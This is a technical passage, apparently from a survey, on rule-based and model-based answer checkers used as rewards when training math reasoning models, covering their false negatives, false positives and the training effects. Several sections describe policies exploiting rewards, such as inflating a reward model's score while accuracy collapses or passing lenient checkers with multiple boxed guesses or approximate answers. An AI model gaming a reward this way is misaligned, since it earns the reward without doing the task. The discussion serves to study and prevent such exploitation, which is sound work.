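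The paper's evidence of reward hacking comes from training DeepSeek-R1 to give helpful answers to general questions. These questions have no answer key, so the team used a reward model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. The team responded by limiting preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. This shows that a policy can exploit a learned reward, but it is weak evidence about a reward model trained for mathematics, because "helpful" is a much vaguer target than "gives the right number".

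*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR two months before DeepSeek-R1, reports a more direct test. Its team trained a policy on GSM8K with an answer check alone, and again with a reward model's score added to the check. The answer check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made average performance across other tests noisier. However, this reward model had learned general preferences between responses and was not specialized like DeepSeekMath's. The VeriGate experiments later tested a specialized reward model on a small policy, and it also did worse than an answer checker.

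The Tulu team still used the reward model, but as a starting point for another network. They trained with proximal policy optimization and got the best results when the algorithm's reward-predicting network began as a copy of the reward model. The reward itself was 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

### Model graders with the reference answer

Some labs used models to grade answers instead of relying on fixed rules alone. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math combined an outcome reward model with rule-based rewards. Kimi k1.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in the same month as DeepSeek-R1, used a model grader that was given the reference answer and reasoned about the solution before judging it.

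A grader like Kimi's has an easier task than DeepSeekMath's reward model because it only has to compare an answer with the reference answer, not judge whether the answer solves the problem.

DeepSeek used this kind of grader too, though not for the math rewards in reinforcement learning. After the first stage of training R1, the team collected about 600,000 reasoning solutions for fine-tuning, keeping only those judged correct. Rules could not grade some of the new problems, so the team gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the solution, and the model wrote an analysis and returned "correct" or "incorrect". DeepSeek concluded that fixed rules and model graders with a reference answer both resist reward hacking well, at least for short, well-defined answers. Its objection was therefore to rewards from a model that has no reference answer.

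The team selected the solutions only once, so the policy could not learn to exploit this grader's mistakes. But a false positive still put a wrong solution into the training data.

### Finding the answer in the text

A rule-based checker must first find the answer in the solution. On GSM8K, the Tulu team's program took the last number in the solution and compared it with the reference answer. This rule is reasonable for school problems, but it would reject a correct solution that ends with a remark such as "rounded to 2 decimals".

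MATH needed more care because models often ignored the requested format, even after seeing examples of it. The team's "flex" method looks for the answer in a standard closing sentence, in the last box, and between the last two dollar signs, which mark math in the typesetting language LaTeX. This sometimes raised a model's score by up to 10 points compared with looking only for the closing sentence, because the program found more of the answers in the same solutions.

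For comparison, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's score on MATH by 1.7 points, from 42.0% to 43.7%. Changing how the program reads answers can therefore affect a score more than the training does. If a checker reads only one format, part of an apparent gain in mathematics may also come from the policy learning that format. The Tulu team reduced this problem by using the flex method for both the training reward and the final test.

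### Choosing problems that the checker can read

Another way to avoid reading errors is to change the problems. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training set of about 17,000 problems whose answers are all integers. The team chose integers because it was hard to write rules for all the formulas, expressions and numbers that appeared as answers on the web. They selected suitable problems and had a language model rewrite others. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c.

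If a problem's answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new reference answer is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, which a program can check with almost no risk of misreading. But (6 + √20)/4 is the same number and gives 30, so the rewritten question has to specify the simplest form. A policy that wrongly finds (1 + √7)/2 also gets 10, and the checker accepts it. The conversion removes many false negatives but occasionally introduces a false positive. If the language model rewrites the problem incorrectly, the question and its reference answer may no longer match.

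DAPO gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under GRPO's formula, this produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove the difference. The length limit cut some solutions off before they reached an answer, so sound reasoning could get a negative reward just for being long. Leaving these solutions out of the update raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30% to 36%.

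With further changes, the score reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek's own run on the same base model, which scored 47%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came with the last change, which replaced problems whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong with problems that gave a training signal. The team did not report a separate test of the integer answers, so their effect on training is unclear.

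Other teams have since adopted this kind of selection. *ReDiPPO* (2026) combines DAPO's set with 40,188 problems from DeepMath-103K, keeping only those with integer answers, which leaves out about three fifths of DeepMath-103K. *LoGRA* (2026) trains on 7,500 problems from DAPO's set. Its evaluation on MATH-500 gives no credit for answers that the program cannot parse.

DeepSeek-R1's training set was broader, with 26,000 math questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The team excluded proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Questions with several parts are also hard to check, since a checker that reads one boxed answer cannot grade each part separately. A designer can split such a question, combine its answers into one number, or drop it.

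The checker therefore influences what the policy learns even before it grades any solutions. A policy trained only on integer answers gets no direct practice stating a general formula, listing every case or writing a complete proof. It may pick up some of these skills from solving other problems, but the reward does not test them. This could help explain why mathematics graduate students found so many invalid arguments behind DeepSeek-R1's correct answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 later addressed this gap by using a model to grade proofs.

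Selecting problems with easily checked answers also makes a checker look more reliable. A checker that is almost perfect on integers may still reject many correct formulas, so its error rate on one training set is a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

### What small models gained

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME results did not improve meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer. The team saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

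A later experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B went better. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So a 7-billion-parameter model can learn from this kind of training, and the earlier failures may have been due as much to the base models as to their size. A base model already specialized in mathematics solves more problems at the start, so more of its groups provide a signal.

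For small models, DeepSeek recommends distillation instead, which means fine-tuning a small model on solutions from a larger one. The team fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, about half of them math solutions, and used no reinforcement learning on the small models.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Alibaba's instruction tuning | 7.9% |
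| Qwen2-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 72.6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both models started from the same base. Distillation scored more than 25 points higher and needed far less computation. The gap between DeepSeek's two 7-billion-parameter models is even larger, but they were built on different generations of Qwen, so the newer base model may explain part of the gap.

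Distillation still used the answer checker, because the small models learned from solutions that a rule or DeepSeek-V3 had accepted. It also required a large model, which DeepSeek had first trained with reinforcement learning.

Distillation and reinforcement learning can also be combined. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled models substantially, but left that work to other researchers. DeepScaleR (2025) applied it to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a rule-based reward. According to its full title, as listed in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the resulting model surpassed o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. This is impressive for such a small model, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have achieved the same result, because the model had already learned from R1's solutions.

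Models that had already received extensive training of other kinds improved less. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve.

### Graders in 2026

Most open reasoning models now rely on automatic checks against a reference answer or a set of tests, according to Gupta and Joshi. Laboratories still add other graders where fixed rules do not work, and Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA used several kinds in one project. They checked their model's programming contest solutions by running them on official test cases. To prepare it for proofs, they had a larger DeepSeek model write 410,000 examples of proofs and 400,000 examples of checking proofs, then fine-tuned their model on both.

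The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs. A former gold medalist marked all of the model's solutions except the one to problem 2, which used long coordinate calculations that would have been hard for a person to check step by step. The team had a model grade that proof using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The grader gave it full marks, 7 of the model's 35 points.

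## What four answer checkers accept and reject

DAPO used only whole-number answers to make checking easy. Most problem collections also include fractions, formulas, sets and intervals, each of which can be written in many ways. Whether a correct solution is rewarded then depends on how the checker handles notation, and checkers differ a lot in this.

### From a boxed answer to a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is 1/3. The policy counts 12 favorable outcomes out of 36 and gives 12/36 as its boxed answer. This is correct, but a checker must go through several stages to confirm it.

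Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker, first extracts the answer using a list of search patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. From a response containing `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`, it extracts `\frac{12}{36}`.

Next, the checker normalizes the text by removing spaces and layout commands and replacing variants of a command with a single form. For example, `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, becomes `\frac`. The checker then parses the result, turning it into a mathematical object that a program can calculate with. Many checkers use SymPy, a free library for algebra, for this step.

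Finally, the checker compares the answer with the reference answer, starting with the test that takes the least compute. The fractions 12/36 and 1/3 differ as text, so a checker that only compares text rejects the answer. A numerical test finds that they match, since both equal 0.333… in decimal form. An algebra test subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result to 0. Algebra is more useful for answers with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, which have no single numerical value.

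Each stage can fail. The last column of the table gives errors made by the checker that Hugging Face used for its public ranking of language models until early 2025. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes these errors.

| Stage | What happens to 12/36 | An error by the old checker |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Comes out of the box as `\frac{12}{36}` | Missed a boxed 5 because it expected the words "Final answer is" |
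| Normalize | Stays the same | Could not handle the percent sign in 100% |
| Parse | Becomes 12 divided by 36 | Read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 |
| Compare as text | Does not match `\frac{1}{3}` | Treated "k = 1" and "1" as different |
| Compare as numbers | Matches | Treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different |
| Compare by algebra | Matches | Treated {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} as different |

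When Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models in the ranking, scores on 1,324 hard MATH problems rose by an average of 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually put their answers in boxes.

Developers encounter similar errors when choosing a checker for training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes comparing five checkers before a training run. One lost the exponent when it read a boxed a², and another sometimes stalled. The team chose Math-Verify and ran a plain text comparison before it. They had to put the reference answer in a box too, because parsing it without one could change the expression.

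Lenient reading can let wrong answers pass. If Math-Verify drops the units from "10 cm", for example, it can also accept "10 m". Some rejections of correct answers are therefore intentional. If the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 by default, although it accepts the interval when the inequality is the reference answer. If it accepted the inequality in the first case, a policy asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying the question. For training, Hugging Face also recommends turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX, so that the policy learns to write valid LaTeX.

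### Testing a checker with rewritten answers

Measuring a checker's errors usually requires a person or a stronger model to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by rewriting a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a space or turning 1/3 into 12/36. The checker then compares the rewritten answer with the original, and any rejection must be a false negative. The same method can detect false positives if the rewrite adds 1 to the answer, because any acceptance is then an error.

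Xin used 43 kinds of rewrite on 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total:

- a string normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath's code, which cleans up the text and compares it
- a SymPy cascade, which compares text, then numbers, then algebraic expressions
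- Math-Verify, set to look only for LaTeX
- Math-Verify, set to look only for plain expressions such as "1/2".

Xin scored each checker only on the forms it was designed to handle, and deciding which forms those are is partly a matter of judgement. The table gives those scores. It also gives the share of all 31,266 rewrites with unchanged meaning that each checker accepts, calculated from Xin's counts.

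| Checker | Accepted, forms it should handle | Accepted, all rewrites | Unreduced fractions such as 12/36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 87.0% | Rejects all |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Returns no verdict |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | Accepts all |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | 41.7% | Rejects all |

The inputs behind the range from 53.8% to 95.2% are not quite identical, though Xin describes them as identical. The string normalizer's score excludes 2,696 unreduced fractions and sets, all of which the normalizer rejects. Including them erases its lead over the SymPy cascade. The cascade also leads slightly, 88.3% to 87.8%, when Xin removes the synthetic answers.

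Despite its more advanced comparisons, the cascade accepted only about 110 more answers than the string normalizer. It can do the arithmetic needed to recognize 12/36 as 1/3, but its parser failed on all 2,062 unreduced fractions, so the arithmetic never ran. Xin used a single version of the parsing software and notes that behavior differs between versions, so the installed version may have caused some of these failures.

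The two Math-Verify configurations disagree on 49.9% of the pairs. In about 44% of pairs, only the LaTeX setting accepts the answer, and in about 6%, only the plain setting does. Hugging Face's documentation recommends using both settings together for model answers and gives this as the default, whereas Xin calls the LaTeX setting the default. Neither score therefore reflects the library's recommended use, but the difference between them is a good reason for papers to report the checker's settings as well as its name.

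A checker can also fail when someone gives it input it wasn't designed for. The string normalizer accepted none of 19,952 boxed answers because it is meant to run after another program has removed the box. Xin does not count this as a defect, but if someone forgot that step in training, every correct boxed solution would get a reward of 0.

### Periods and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures in Xin's test. They accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, which accepted 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a period or a line break. The test began with a report from Hugging Face that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, supposedly because of difficult LaTeX.

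Rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation account for 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures, partly because they make up half of the test. The setting rejected 37.2% of them and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Sets cause few of the failures mainly because the test included only 634 of them, compared with 15,704 whitespace and punctuation rewrites. The LaTeX setting accepts about 97% of all other rewrites.

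The effect on training depends on how often the policy puts a period or a line break after its answer. If only some correct rollouts for a problem have the extra period, those without it earn the reward, and the policy can learn to leave it out. If they all have it, none earns a reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. A checker that fails on one rollout is more likely to fail on others for the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures in the same group of eight rollouts, although part of it may come from the difficulty of the problems.

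### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

Numerical comparison needs some tolerance, or 0.33333 would never match 1/3. Xin's SymPy cascade uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. It accepts an answer *a* for a reference answer *r* if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

The answer 0.33333 passes because it differs from 1/3 by about 0.0000033, well below the limit of 0.000033. But the limit grows with the reference answer, so the checker accepts some wrong answers when the reference is a large whole number.

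| Reference answer | Largest difference accepted | Reference answer plus 1 | Wrong whole numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,001 rejected | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 accepted | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100,001 accepted | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,001 accepted | 200 |

In the audit, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's overall false-positive rate of 16.0% therefore mostly reflects the share of large reference answers in the test. With the same tolerance, the cascade would accept no off-by-one answers on AIME problems, whose answers run from 0 to 999, but would accept all of them on a set of counting problems with answers in the millions.

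Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, where a solver may forget the empty set or count an endpoint twice. This checker accepts any answer within 0.01% of the reference, so when the count is large enough, an off-by-one answer earns the same reward as the correct one. A policy might even learn to estimate large answers instead of counting exactly. An easy fix is to require an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number.

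### Crashes and rejections

A checker may also fail to return a verdict because its parser crashes or the comparison takes too long. Xin ran each comparison separately with a five-second limit and counted these cases separately from rejections. The SymPy cascade rejected no correct answers. It accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and returned no verdict on the rest. The string normalizer always returned a verdict, so its failures on correct answers were all rejections.

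Counting a crash as a rejection can make a bad checker look good. For example, if a checker crashed whenever the answer was a set, its false-positive rate on wrong sets would be 0%, even though it couldn't tell a right set from a wrong one. Xin therefore reports the share of inputs that got a verdict and leaves the error rate blank where none did.

Fixing a false rejection requires a better comparison rule, while fixing a crash requires a better parser or a second checker that can read the answer. The checker in CAMEL-AI's open-source toolkit (*Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*) makes it possible to choose between these repairs by returning "error" instead of "wrong" if it cannot parse either the answer or the reference answer.

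The training program still has to turn that error into a reward. Suppose two of a problem's eight rollouts are correct, and the checker crashes on one of the correct ones. If the program counts the crash as 0, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If the program leaves the rollout out, the accepted solution gets +2.45, the wrong ones get −0.41 each, and the one that crashed the checker has no effect on the update.

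Leaving out a solution whose answer the checker can't read is fairer to that solution, but it also removes the penalty for unreadable answers. On a problem that the policy usually gets wrong, an answer that crashes the checker would then be safer than a readable wrong answer. When grading solutions, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes a problem if the reference solution has no box, but counts the answer as wrong if the model's solution has none. This is a sensible compromise because a missing reference answer is a fault in the data, while a policy can learn to use a box.

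### From rewrites to real solutions

Xin trained no model, so the audit does not measure how much these errors would change what a policy learns. The acceptance rates also depend on the mix of rewrites, which differs from the mix in real solutions. For example, a policy might write unreduced fractions all the time and never end an answer with a line break. Rejection rates for real solutions could therefore be higher or lower than those in the audit. Xin suggests that the audit's rates are a lower bound because real solutions can differ from the reference answer in more ways, but real solutions may also contain fewer of the tested variations.

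Settings also matter when checkers are tested on real solutions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) collected 750 solutions by three models to problems with answers that are hard to check. Math-Verify accepted 38.6% of the correct solutions when called directly and 68.4% when used as packaged in verl, a library for reinforcement learning. An older checker in verl accepted 10.1%. Each of these three setups accepted fewer than 2% of the wrong solutions.

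These problems were unusually hard for checkers, so the rates would probably be higher on an ordinary training set. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested Math-Verify only on answers where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3 and reports an even more extreme result, with Math-Verify judging only 10 of 168 answers correctly. This mainly shows that o3 was usually right when the two disagreed. The error rate on solutions sampled from the policy is more useful for training, and *TinyV* (2025) reports that false negatives on such solutions slow learning.

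### Two checkers, either of which may accept

One way to reduce false rejections is to use two checkers and accept an answer if either one accepts it. Meta did this for its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), using Math-Verify and a checker its team wrote. The team's checker builds a set of equivalent expressions for the policy's answer and another for the reference answer, and accepts the answer if the two sets share an expression.

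The program builds one set of expressions from the submitted answer and another from the reference answer, and accepts the answer if the sets share an expression. It adds expressions by cleaning up the text, computing decimals to a limited precision, and simplifying with SymPy. For 12/36, the set might start with the LaTeX fraction, then gain "12/36", its decimal value, and the simplified fraction 1/3. The answer passes because 1/3 is also in the reference answer's set. For matrices and intervals, the program repeats the process on each part.

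In Xin's counts, the string normalizer accepts 87.0% of all rewrites and Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepts 79.9%. They disagree on 31.4%, so at least one of them accepts about 99% (half the sum of the three figures). The normalizer accepts most of the stray punctuation that Math-Verify rejects, and Math-Verify accepts the unreduced fractions that the normalizer rejects. Most of the rewrites that both reject are sets. Combining two checkers that reject the same kinds of rewrites would help much less. The normalizer and the SymPy cascade together, for example, would accept hardly any more than the cascade alone.

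Pairing two checkers is risky because a wrong answer passes if either one accepts it. The normalizer and Math-Verify both rejected every off-by-one answer in the audit, so the pair would too. If the SymPy cascade replaced the normalizer, the pair would accept all 206 of the large wrong numbers, however strict Math-Verify is. Meta's checker also compares decimals, so it could make the same kind of error if its precision is too low.

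Even rare false positives can noticeably lower precision on hard problems, where few solutions are correct. Suppose two checkers each wrongly reject 14% of correct answers and wrongly accept 0.3% of wrong ones, their errors are independent, and an answer is accepted if either checker accepts it. Together they reject only about 2% of correct answers but accept about 0.6% of wrong ones. If a weak policy produces 1,000 solutions and 20 are correct, the pair would accept about 20 correct solutions and 6 wrong ones, for a precision of 77%, compared with about 85% for one checker alone. With a stronger policy that gets 250 right, the pair's precision stays above 98%, and it is clearly the better choice.

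Meta's reward is much stricter about format. A solution earns +1 only if it also has exactly one box and exactly one marker for the end of its reasoning. Otherwise it gets −1, so a correct solution that boxes an intermediate result as well as the final answer counts as wrong. This rule creates some false negatives that neither checker can prevent, but it stops the policy from earning the reward by boxing several guesses.

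The second checker can also be a language model, as in the hybrid system that Huang and colleagues tested. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), SymPy compares each answer first, and three models judge the ones it rejects. A rejected answer passes only if at least two of the three models accept it. The study used this system to evaluate finished models, where a few extra calls to large models are practical.

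## TinyV: training when correct answers are marked wrong

In *TinyV*, a team mostly at the University of Washington describes a 1.5-billion-parameter grader of the same name that is small enough to recheck rejected answers during training. The team also measured how often a checker rejects correct answers and how those rejections affect training.

### 226,000 rejected solutions

The team started with Big-Math-RL-Verified, a version of Big-Math with over 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote four solutions to each problem, and Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based checker, graded them. Prime rejected the boxed answers in about 226,000 solutions. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared these answers with the reference answers. The team counted a rejection as a false negative only if both models judged the answer correct.

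The two models identified 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of the rejected solutions. The team read 200 of them and found only one that was actually wrong. They did not report a similar check of the other rejected solutions, so the models may have missed some.

The abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, but the paper's counts show that it is a share of the rejected ones. The model produced about a million solutions, four for each of 250,000 problems, and the 87,000 correct ones that Prime rejected are roughly 9% of that total. If nearly all the solutions Prime accepted were correct, it rejected about one correct solution in ten, which is fairly close to the one in seven that Huang and colleagues found for other checkers.

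Grok-3-mini sorted the false negatives into seven kinds. The first three rows of the table are the most common, in that order.

| Kind of difference | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Order or layout of a list | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
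| Choice of symbol | … + πk | … + nπ |

Stray spaces and periods caused most of the failures in Xin's test with rewritten answers, but wording matters more here. A rule-based program has no general way to tell that "odd" answers the question in the first row. In some of the other cases, the right verdict depends on how strict the grader should be. For example, 85.71 is approximately 600/7, so a designer who wants exact answers would reject the match, as Prime did.

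### Fewer problems to learn from

To see how false negatives affect training, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, using Prime's grades as the reward, and then had language models regrade the rollouts. Early in training, Prime marked every rollout wrong on about 50% of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once. This gap narrowed later in training.

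About 20% of all rollouts were false negatives. An ordinary training set would probably have fewer, because the team chose problems on which the distilled model had a low success rate. If that rate was based on Prime's grades, the selection favored problems that Prime often misgrades.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument that false negatives slow learning. It measures how far one update moves the policy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

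D_k = KL(π_{k−1} ‖ π_k)

Here π_k is the policy after step *k*. The theorem states that D_k is larger at every step with correct grades than with false negatives. It assumes that, with correct grades, the policy's success rate rises at every step but never doubles in a single step.

The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the gap between the two runs' success rates stays the same from one step to the next. Both runs would then improve at the same pace, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one learns more slowly. In the May 2025 version, the proof drops some second-derivative terms without showing that the result holds without them. Even a valid proof would only show that the policy changes more with correct grades, and a larger change is not always a better one. The regraded rollouts are much better evidence because they show directly which problems lost their reward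 signal.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

TinyV grades an answer only if Prime has rejected it. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, but not the reasoning, and returns "True" or "False". If it returns "True", the rollout gets the full reward.

The team built TinyV by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their data included the rejected solutions from Big-Math, with the large models' verdicts as labels. They also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write new variants of correct answers, for example with different LaTeX or a rounded number, and had language models check them. They chose 159,000 of 638,000 examples for training, half labeled "True" and half "False".

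TinyV added only 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote out an analysis before each verdict produced similar policies, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

The paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts a wrong answer, and TinyV can only add to Prime's false positives. Suppose TinyV accepts 5% of the wrong answers it sees, independently. If all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, the chance that TinyV accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The policy would then learn a wrong solution from a problem that should have had no effect on training.

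A rate of 5% is plausible for a grader of this size. Tao and colleagues tested another 1.5-billion-parameter grader on problems from HardVerify-Math, a test set the TinyV team built from problems where Prime had rejected a correct answer. That grader accepted 6.3% of wrong solutions and 49.5% of correct ones. Math-Verify, as packaged in verl, accepted fewer wrong solutions and more correct ones. A policy may also learn to exploit a small grader's mistakes, as one did in the hybrid system that Huang and colleagues tested.

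### Most of the gain is on one test

The team trained both Qwen models with Prime alone and with Prime plus TinyV, on 5,000 problems known to cause false negatives.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime + TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime + TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
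| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose by 2.6 points, almost entirely because of a 10-point gain on HardVerify-Math; the average gain on the other three tests was 0.2 points. The more specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained an average of 1.6 points on those three, mainly because of AMC, where the difference appears to be about four questions.

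The grading may have affected this pattern. The team graded the last three tests with Prime, which gave no credit for correct answers it could not parse, and this could hide some of TinyV's benefit. They graded HardVerify-Math with language models, and TinyV had been trained on language models' verdicts. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from the policy writing answers in forms that such models accept.

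The team also trained both policies on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers, using Prime alone. These policies scored only 53.01% and 55.82% on HardVerify-Math, but their results on the other tests were mixed. Choosing problems to suit the checker may leave a policy less prepared for other kinds of answer. However, half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which also supplied the harder training problems, so part of the difference may come from training on problems from the same collection.

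### More accurate graders as rewards

If false negatives were the main obstacle to learning, a much more accurate grader should produce a much better policy. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained graders with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the final answer in a solution and compare it with the reference answer. On the math questions in their test set, Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time, the smallest xVerify model 94.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter xVerify model 96.4%.

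Qwen2.5-7B improved by 18.4% over its performance before reinforcement learning when xVerify provided the reward, a larger gain than with Math-Verify. The 18.4% is the whole gain from training, so the better grader contributed much less than that.

Tao and colleagues made a more useful comparison by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five rewards. They used one set of 2,000 problems on which a sampled solution had passed Math-Verify and another 2,000 on which the sampled solution had failed. The table gives average scores on four tests whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check.

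| Reward | Trained on problems that passed: easy / hard to check | Trained on problems that failed: easy / hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model grader | 58.6 / 58.4 | 53.8 / 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as grader | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 |

When the checker could read the training answers, replacing it with a model grader changed the average on the easily checked tests by at most 0.3 points, because there were few false negatives to correct. When the training problems were ones that had failed the check, using model graders led to scores 6 to 8 points higher than using Math-Verify alone, which left the policy slightly below its starting score of 48.2. Some of these problems had failed only because the sampled solution was wrong, so they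 were probably harder to solve as well as harder to grade.

Another reason model graders may help so little is that GRPO can tolerate some false negatives, as long as the checker accepts at least one correct rollout per problem. Gupta and Joshi's survey also concludes that random grading errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final score when the training budget is fixed.

### HERO: ranking solutions with the same verdict

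The best results in the table came from HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which does not overturn any of the checker's verdicts. The checker decides whether a solution gets a reward near 1 or near 0, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model makes small adjustments within each band. If *s* runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring solution with a given verdict to 1 for the highest, the rewards are

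accepted: 1 − β + 2βs

rejected: −α + 2αs

When α and β are both 0.05, accepted solutions get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. A correct solution that the checker rejects therefore ranks below every accepted solution, however highly the reward model scores it.

HERO also gives the policy something to learn from when all the verdicts are the same. If the checker rejects all four rollouts in a group and the reward model spaces them evenly, their rewards are 0.05, 0.017, −0.017 and −0.05. GRPO's usual formula turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As with DeepSeekMath's finer grades, small differences in reward produce a full-sized update.

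Tao and colleagues found that ranking only the rejected solutions helped more than ranking only the accepted ones. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference. These results suggest that HERO gains more from getting a training signal on problems that would otherwise provide none than from judging solutions more accurately.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The paper attributes a gain of 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math to this weighting. But GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, which cancels any factor they share, so the weight should have almost no effect unless the training omitted that division. The gain could also be chance, since the sampling error of a single score on this 250-question test is nearly 3 points.

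The bands matter because reward models are easy to exploit. When Tao and colleagues used the reward model alone on the problems that had failed the check, its average score rose from below 5 to over 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to almost zero. Simply adding the reward model's score to the checker's verdict also worked much less well than HERO. But when the checker rejects every rollout, HERO ranks them by the reward model alone, so a policy could still learn to exploit the reward model on those problems.

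### When a checker rejects every correct rollout

The effect of false negatives depends on how they are spread across problems. Suppose four of a problem's eight rollouts are correct and the checker rejects 14% of correct solutions. If it rejects all four, the problem gives no signal. The chance of this is 0.14⁴, or about 0.04%, if each rejection is independent, but 14% if the checker always accepts or rejects all four together. Correct rollouts for the same problem share the same answer, often in the same form, so the checker is likely to treat them alike.

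The counts in *TinyV* indicate that false negatives cluster on particular problems. If the 87,000 false negatives had been spread randomly across the million solutions, they would have affected about 76,000 problems. They affected only 40,000, with an average of more than two false negatives per four solutions. The model solved most of the problems, so differences in difficulty can explain only a small part of the clustering.

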